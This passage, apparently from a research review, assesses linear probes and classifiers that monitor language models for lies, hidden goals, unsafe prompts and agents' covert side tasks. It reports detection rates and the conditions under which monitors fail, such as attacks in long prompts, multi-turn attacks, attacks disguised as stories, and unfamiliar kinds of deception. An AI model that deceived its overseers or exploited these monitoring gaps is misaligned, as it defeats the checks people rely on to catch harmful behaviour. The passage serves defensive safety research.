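| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Chooses a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds and much worse for the third. The mean over the four datasets changed little, from 0.485 to 0.46, because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

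One reason is that a probe's direction at each layer combines everything that separated its training classes there. Whether that combination separates new cases depends on the layer and both datasets, so the layer with the best score on the training data can be a poor choice for another kind of lie. On the last dataset, the probe ranked honest answers above lies most of the time. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of about 0.87, but nobody would know to do this without labelled cases of that kind.

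The choice of layer can also matter very little. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, probed Qwen3-4B for unsafe behaviour in transcripts of AI agents. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each class and averages the results across the two classes. It peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was 79.0 at the last layer.

### Does combining layers help?

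Combining layers usually helps, and it avoids having to bet on one layer. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested this for unsafe prompts on nine models and seven benchmarks. At each layer, their method measures which side of the boundary between safe and unsafe a prompt falls on, and how far away it is, in three different ways. A second classifier then combines summaries of these measurements over all layers. Jiao and Anderson select the most useful entries at each layer and combine them. Their results below are for Qwen3-4B:

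| Study | Measure | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and Park | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Sim and Park | Detection rate at 3% false positives | 56.4% | 64.3% |
| Sim and Park | AUROC, benchmark left out of training | 0.842 | 0.898 |
| Jiao and Anderson | Macro-F1, familiar benchmarks | 80.7 | 86.2 |
| Jiao and Anderson | Macro-F1, benchmark left out of training | 62.6 | 65.7 |

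A simple model explains both the gain and its limits. Suppose n layers have equally good, normally distributed scores, and every pair of layers has a correlation of ρ between their errors. Averaging the scores multiplies the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With many layers, the factor by which the separation grows approaches 1/√ρ. If ρ is 0.8, the separation can grow by at most 12%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.941 to 0.960 and the detection rate at 3% false positives from 63% to 72%. A small gain in AUROC can bring a much larger gain in detection rate at a strict threshold, as Sim and Park found.

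Results also depend on how the layers are combined. When Sim and Park scored each layer's activations by their position along the difference between class means, combining all layers gave an AUROC of 0.911, below the best single layer. On benchmarks left out of training, the same method reached 0.889 and beat the single layer. Class means seem to separate familiar data less well but transfer better to new data. But on the three hardest benchmarks, the full method detected only 29.1% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, while a version using only distances to the class means detected 37.5%.

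### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and have since put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained most designs only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares a linear probe that averages over tokens, the design they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as a judge:

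| Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a short attack hardly affects the average. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens, and a 1,000-token attack makes up about 0.1% of a prompt that long. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on longer texts because they offer more chances for one. One design that used the highest token scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82%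 of harmless long prompts.

The developers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. A probe's published detection rate depends partly on how errors are weighted. If false alarms counted for less, the same probe would miss fewer attacks but flag more ordinary requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate text classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of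 exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Nobody knows how many attacks occur in real traffic, so it can't be used to measure how many the system missed. Anthropic therefore also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that obtained detailed answers to most of the test questions. This result is for the probe and the text classifier together. It is also for harmful exchanges, and developers can write labelled examples of these much more easily than examples of strategic deception.

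### Why a silent probe is weak evidence

How much a probe's silence should reassure its user depends on how often it stays silent when the property is present. For a probe with detection rate d and false positive rate f,

odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

With AgentDecept's detection rate of 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 0.82, which lowers a 50% probability only to 45%. An alarm multiplies the odds by 18.9, which raises the same probability to 95%. The absence of an alarm would be much stronger evidence at a 5% false positive rate, where the probe caught all 37 deceptive runs. But with so few runs, that result is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 92%, and it applies only to deception of the same kind.

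The detection rate may be close to zero on a new kind of deception. At the default threshold, Moustafa and colleagues' probe caught 1% or fewer of the lies in which the model denied hazardous knowledge. Another probe, trained on half of that dataset, had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half. The comparison isn't exact, because the second probe used activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. But it shows that the first probe's low detection rate didn't mean the model's activations lacked information about the lies.

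Jiao and Anderson found a similar gap in agent transcripts between openly harmful content and tool misuse, such as making a payment when the user only asked for a review. The directions for these two kinds of harm were almost at right angles in the models' activations, and a direction fitted to one detected the other less accurately.

A better probe may also succeed where an earlier one failed. According to *Telling FIBS*, Cooney and colleagues found that probes were ineffective on models trained to have a hidden goal. The FIBS probes, which use more training data and combine several layers and tokens, worked in the same setting. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The most complex probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

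Developers need to test a safety probe on confirmed examples of the behaviour they are worried about, at the threshold they intend to use, before they treat the absence of an alarm as reassuring. Such examples are scarce for strategic deception.

### The case for using probes

A probe on the model that serves users adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. A probe saves less computation if it needs a separate model, as in Jiao and Anderson's system, but that system still took only 40 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 215 for a guard model of the same size that generates its verdict as text.

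A probe can also raise an alarm before the model writes anything, so the system can stop before responding. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached a probe to Llama-3.2-3B that reads the model's representations of all prompt tokens at all layers. Its F1 score for toxic prompts was 84.5 when training and test data came from the same source. It scored 72.9 when trained on a different dataset, slightly above the 70.8 of WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters.

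For hallucinations, a probe's main advantage may be early warning. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe in all tested models above 410 million parameters. It recommends combining the two.

Probes can also compete with text monitors on more complex behaviour. FIBS tested agents that had been instructed to carry out a hidden side task while working for a user. After each step, it asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On another, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These text monitors couldn't read the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the activations the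 probe read may have reflected both.

A second check can remove most of a probe's false alarms. In the illustration above, the strictest threshold produces 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose a slower monitor then checks only those 1,018 runs and flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the honest ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 17 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain. The two stages together still miss the other 83 deceptive runs, so a first-stage probe needs a looser threshold than one that acts alone.

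Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, though errors are never fully independent. Combining the probe with the larger of the two text classifiers stopped more attacks than either did alone. Google DeepMind combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, passing about 8% of cases to Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in both error rates was large.
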